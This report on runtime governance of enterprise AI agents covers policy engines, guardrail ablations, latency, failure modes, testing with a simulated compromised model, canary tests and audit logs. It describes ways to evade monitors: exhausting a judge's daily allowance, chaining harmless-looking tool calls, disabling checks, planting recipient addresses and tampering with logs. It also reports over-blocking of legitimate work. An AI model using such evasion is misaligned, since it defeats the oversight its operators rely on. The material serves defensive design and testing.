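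Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines don't suit agents because they evaluate one request at a time, on behalf of one user, with no memory of the session, and can only allow or deny. In the proposed design, one component decides using the full session context, and the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data enforce the decision together. The component can also pause an action, escalate it to a person, modify its arguments, defer it, roll it back or narrow the agent's permissions. Tallam tested the deciding component, which took less than ten microseconds per decision, but not the full system with a working agent. Amazon's temporal policies have since addressed some of the limitations of existing engines.

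Bensalem and colleagues make the strongest claim, that safe agents need three layers. They argue that a plan must fit the user's instructions and the rules, the system must be allowed to act in the current situation, and the execution must stay within safe limits. The facts needed to verify these conditions become available at different times, so no check at a single moment can verify all three. They add that a single program running at all three moments would still contain the three layers.

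This is a good argument for checking at several moments, and it matches the reason for checking Dana's request before, during and after inference. But it doesn't show that three is the right number for an office assistant. The paper's worked example is a care robot, and the third layer controls physical quantities such as speed and force, which have no counterpart in an email. The paper reports no experiments, and it lists estimating the layers' success rates for language-model agents as an open problem.

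Of these four designs, only *SAFESHIELD* has end-to-end results. Zhou and colleagues removed its stages in turn and sent it 400 harmful requests.

| Stages in use | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 297 ms |
| All except the output check | 0.25% | 286 ms |
| All except the input check | 6.75% | 4,008 ms |
| Neither input nor output check | 16.5% | 2,436 ms |

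The output check made no difference to the attack success rate when the input check was also running, but without the input check, it stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The output check was therefore useful as a backup, which testing only the complete system would not have shown. However, all these attacks were in the user's request, which favoured the input check.

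The protection also blocked more harmless requests from ordinary users. On a set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, *SAFESHIELD* blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.5% for the unprotected model. It stopped 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0%. The tests used a single model with four billion parameters, and the system answered questions without calling tools, so the rates may be quite different for an agent.

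### A time budget for Dana's request

Each check also adds delay. Suppose Dana's session involves four model calls, five retrieved files and three tool calls. Yashwant and colleagues give nine seconds as the typical time for a model call, so the model calls alone take 36 seconds. Published figures give a rough estimate of the delay the checks add.

| Check | Published time | One after another | In parallel |
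|---|---|---|---|
| Role rule and three tool-call rules | Under 0.1 ms each (Microsoft) | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Personal-data detectors on five files | 13 ms each (Yashwant and colleagues) | 65 ms | No extra time |
| Small guard model on five files | 97 ms each (Qwen3Guard) | 485 ms | 97 ms |
| Name recogniser on the draft | 13 ms (Yashwant and colleagues) | 13 ms | No extra time |
| Model judge on the draft | 2,089 ms (Fokou) | 2,089 ms | 2,089 ms |
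| Total | | About 2.7 s | About 2.2 s |

The checks therefore add 6% to 7% to the model's own time. The researchers measured these times on different machines and texts, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. The model judge accounts for most of the delay, and the slowest 1% of its replies took about 4.8 seconds or longer. Poor integration can affect delay as much as model size does. Fokou's small classifier took 1.9 seconds per action because of the way his software loaded it, while this kind of model normally needs 10 to 50 milliseconds.

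Checks can run in parallel if none depends on another's result. The engine can examine all five files at once, and run the name recogniser and the model judge on the draft at the same time. But it has to finish checking the files before their text enters the context, and the draft before the email tool runs.

The model could also start work while the engine checks the wording of Dana's request, and the engine would discard the output if the check failed. This is safe only until the model proposes a tool call or displays text. It is never safe when Restricted data goes to an outside provider, because sending the data already discloses it.

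Checks can also save time. In the test with harmful requests, *SAFESHIELD* was more than ten times as fast with its input check as without it, because the check stopped most requests before the system generated an answer. It doesn't save time on legitimate requests like Dana's.

Human approval takes much longer than any of these checks. If the payroll manager takes twenty minutes to approve the email, a faster guard model makes no noticeable difference, but the standing approval for quarterly totals removes the wait. Generating a policy for each request, as Sapien does, would probably also take longer than all the checks in the table combined.

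### When a check breaks down

A check can crash, time out or lose access to the facts it needs, and the company should decide in advance what happens then. Tallam's design fails closed, so an action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it confirms the part it checks. Failing closed is right for an email that nobody can recall once it is sent, but applying it to everything would let a fault in a minor check stop all work. Dana's company might decide as follows.

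| What breaks down | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| The gateway can't verify Dana's token | Refuses every request that uses it |
| The label catalogue is unavailable | Treats every file as Restricted |
| The guard on the auditor's email times out | Tries again, then holds the email for the payroll manager |
| The decision log can't accept entries | Refuses actions on Restricted data but allows searches of the staff handbook |
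| The tone check on a reply to Dana crashes | Releases the reply if the disclosure checks have passed, and records the failure |

Failing closed also has risks. Anyone who can crash a check can stop the work that depends on it, and employees who can't use the assistant may paste salaries into an outside chatbot instead. Fokou compares this with older antivirus software that was so intrusive that people switched it off. The company therefore needs an approved fallback. For the audit, Dana could run the fixed query herself and paste the totals into a template.

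A system can also lose protection gradually without refusing anything. If the classifier's file is missing, Fokou's agent starts with the pattern rules alone and logs a single warning. By default, it also allows the language model 100 evaluations per day, then relies on the rules and the classifier. He considers this safe, but the language model accounted for 73 of the 280 blocked attacks in his tests. An attacker in control of the agent could use up the allowance with harmless actions before attempting a harmful one. Once the allowance runs out, a company should refuse any irreversible action that would have needed the language model's evaluation.

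The same agent handles its sandbox more strictly. Each time it starts, it tries to write a file, read a known file, contact an unauthorised address and reach the process that checks its actions. If any attempt succeeds, the sandbox is faulty and the system does not start.

### Testing the rules

Testing should begin with the individual rules. A unit test gives the decision point one request with known facts and compares the result with the expected decision. Mistakes are most likely at the limits of a rule and where facts are missing, so Dana's company might include these tests for the auditor's email:

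```
Total for 10 people, contract in force            Allow
Total for 9 people, no recorded approval          Deny
Total for 10 people, day after contract ends      Deny
Total for 10 people, planted address in "cc"      Deny
Total for 10 people, check for names not run      Deny
```

Thousands of such tests run in seconds, so the company can run all of them after every change to the rules. They show that the decision point reaches the right decision, but not that every email goes through the gateway. In the Copilot fault, for example, a unit test of the customers' rule would have passed.

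### Tests that assume a compromised model

Tests with a well-behaved model can make a weak policy engine look strong. When Fokou first tried his attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the models refused every one whether or not his checks were on, so the results didn't show whether the checks worked.

He then replaced the model with a program that sent harmful tool calls straight to the checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The 280 attacks included disguised commands, chains of calls that looked harmless individually, and attempts to disable the checks themselves. He also sent 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files, building software and sending email.

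| Setting | Attacks blocked, of 280 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 | 0 |
| Maximum security | 280 | 18 |

The settings differ in how they use the small classifier. By default, seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, skip it and go to the language model. At maximum security, the classifier examines everything, and it caused 14 of the 18 wrongful blocks. It was trained on text labelled as prompt injections or harmless, and it misclassified the contents of ordinary files and emails as injections. The three attacks that succeeded under the default setting were all ambiguous actions, such as deleting a temporary file, that the language model classified as harmless.

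These results probably overstate the protection, because Fokou refined the rules on the same attacks. His first version left password files and system folders unprotected, so he added rules for them, along with 17 patterns for dangerous commands, before reporting the results. A company can also refine its rules on one set of attacks, but it then needs to test them on a second set that the rule writers haven't seen. Fokou's checks also examine only the command that starts a script, not the script itself.

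Dana's company could build a similar test in a copy of its system with invented employees. The test program would propose emails to the planted address, put that address in the CC field, split a payroll table across several messages and attach a spreadsheet with a hidden sheet. Since the test doesn't use a model, its results remain valid when the company changes models.

### End-to-end tests

*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes a test of the whole system that can reveal paths around the gateway, which a test of the gateway alone can't. The tester puts a harmless instruction in a public document and an invented secret, called a canary, in a private document that only one test user may read. That user then asks a question likely to retrieve both documents. The canary must not appear in any answer, link or tool call that would carry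 it beyond that user.

In another of Kota's tests, an agent receives one narrow task, such as summarising a contract in a particular folder. Other folders contain invented records that the user is allowed to read but that are unrelated to the task. The agent passes if it asks before opening them. This test can catch an assistant that stays within Dana's rights but reads far more than her request requires.

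Kota recommends keeping a record for each test, with the expected result, the versions of the model and rules, the person responsible for fixing a failure, and the changes that require repeating the test. For the canary test, these changes include a new model, a rebuilt search index and a different way of displaying links. Software suppliers may make such changes on their own, so the company should also repeat the test on a schedule.

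### Wrongful blocking and trial runs

A policy engine that blocked everything would pass every attack test, so the company also needs to test it on legitimate tasks. It can take these from real work, such as last year's requests to the payroll team with the names replaced. The company should record which check caused each wrongful block so that it can find bad rules, like the baggage check in the airline study.

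Small test sets can be misleading. If a system blocks none of 50 legitimate actions, its true rate of wrongful blocking could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of cases. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 legitimate tasks without a wrongful block. The same rule applies to attacks only if the test cases resemble the attacks the company will face, which nobody knows in advance.

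After these tests, the company can run the engine on real work for a few weeks, logging its decisions without enforcing them. The payroll team then reviews the calls the engine would have refused and finds legitimate tasks missing from the test set, such as an unusual request at the end of the tax year.

The trial gives little protection while it lasts. Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled version in which the input check recorded its rejections but the system ignored them. The system stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, because later safeguards caught only part of what the input check had found. A company should therefore keep its existing rules in force during the trial and run only the new ones in log-only mode. If it has no rules yet, the assistant should have no access to Restricted data until the trial ends.

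The log also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. It might have found a permitted way to finish the task or tried several forbidden ones. A second trial, with enforcement for a small group of users, can show how agents respond to refusals before the whole company depends on the system.

### Systems that passed their tests and failed

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about AI testing several times in 2026. Kota reports that across the surveys, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release had launched an agent or other language-model feature in the past year that passed the tests but later failed in use. In October the figure was 42%, and about half of those failures reached customers. The 24% of respondents who let agents change live systems without human review reported far more failures that testing had missed.

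The June survey covered 157 companies. Only one in twenty fully trusted automated tests, according to Machine Learning Times (2026), which republished VentureBeat's account. Two thirds still let agent changes go live based on automated tests alone, or were working towards doing so.

These figures are only a rough guide. The participants in the June survey chose to take part and came from companies with at least 100 employees, as *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* explains, so they may not represent companies in general. The questions covered failures of every kind, though a wrong answer to a customer is very different from a leaked payroll file. The surveys also counted companies, not systems, so a company with fifty AI features and one failure counts the same as one whose only feature failed. Still, the figures suggest that passing internal tests is weak evidence that a system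 will work, which is a reason to keep testing after launch.

### Rule owners and temporary exceptions

Every rule needs an owner who can explain what it is for. The payroll manager should own the rule on salary figures, because the IT department can judge whether the code works but not whether an auditor needs figures with names attached. The company should store the owner's name, the reason for the rule and its tests alongside the code. When an owner leaves, someone else has to take over their rules, or people will be afraid to change them.

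Temporary exceptions easily become permanent. Suppose a law firm handling a pay dispute needs three named salaries until the end of January. If an administrator simply adds the firm to the list of approved recipients, it may still be there in five years. Tallam's design gives each permission its own expiry time, and a company can get the same effect by writing the date into the rule. In Cedar, a permit rule can't override a forbid rule, so the exception belongs in the "unless" part of the named-figures rule:

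```
unless {
  resource in Recipients::"PayrollStaff" ||
  (resource in Recipients::"DisputeLawyers" &&
   context has date && context.date <= 20270131)
}
```

The gateway supplies the date as a number. Without the "context has date" test, a missing date would make Cedar ignore the forbid rule for emails to the law firm. The company also needs a permit rule for the law firm with the same end date, and it can limit that rule to a message the payroll manager has approved. If the dispute continues past that date, the manager has to renew the exception, which is a good time to ask whether the firm still needs the data.

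### What the decision log records

When something goes wrong, the company needs to know which check allowed it and why. *SAFESHIELD* records, for each decision, which stage made it, the rule or threshold that applied, the evidence it used, the outcome, the time and an identifier for the request. It also records permissions, because a log of refusals alone can't explain how a leak got through. An entry for the email to the planted address might look like this:

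```
time:      2027-01-12 10:42:07
session:   7f3a, for dana, through company-assistant
proposed:  send_email to an unapproved address
decision:  Deny
rules:     version 14; no permit rule applied,
           named-figures rule applied
facts:     context label Restricted and untrusted,
           namesPeople true
text:      stored separately, payroll investigators only
```

The rule version matters because the rules may have changed by the time anyone investigates. An investigator who has the version and the facts can rerun the decision and get the same result. When a decision relies on a model's score, the log should also record that score and the model's version, because the same text may get a different score later.

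An attacker who has succeeded may try to remove the evidence. Fokou's agent can't read or change its own log. Each log entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

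The log is sensitive too. One example entry in *SAFESHIELD* contains the user's complete prompt, and in Dana's company a prompt might include salaries. Even without the text, the log shows who asked about whose pay and which employees were part of an investigation. Its list of refusals would also help an attacker find gaps in the rules. The company should label the log Restricted, store full texts separately and keep both out of the assistant's search. The administrators who maintain the rules can usually work with entries that leave out names.

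### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 left these duties unchanged, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act with the amendments marked.

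The duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, the category relevant to workplace software.

Whether they will cover Dana's assistant depends on what the company uses it for. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists tools for employment and managing workers as high-risk and gives CV-sorting software as an example. An assistant that only summarises salary totals for an auditor is probably not high-risk, but one that recommends pay rises or ranks employees might be. The company should have a lawyer review the classification before adding such a feature.

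Data-protection law applies to the log in either case, because the entries contain personal data about Dana and the colleagues whose pay she works on. The company therefore needs to justify how long it keeps the entries and set a date for deleting them.
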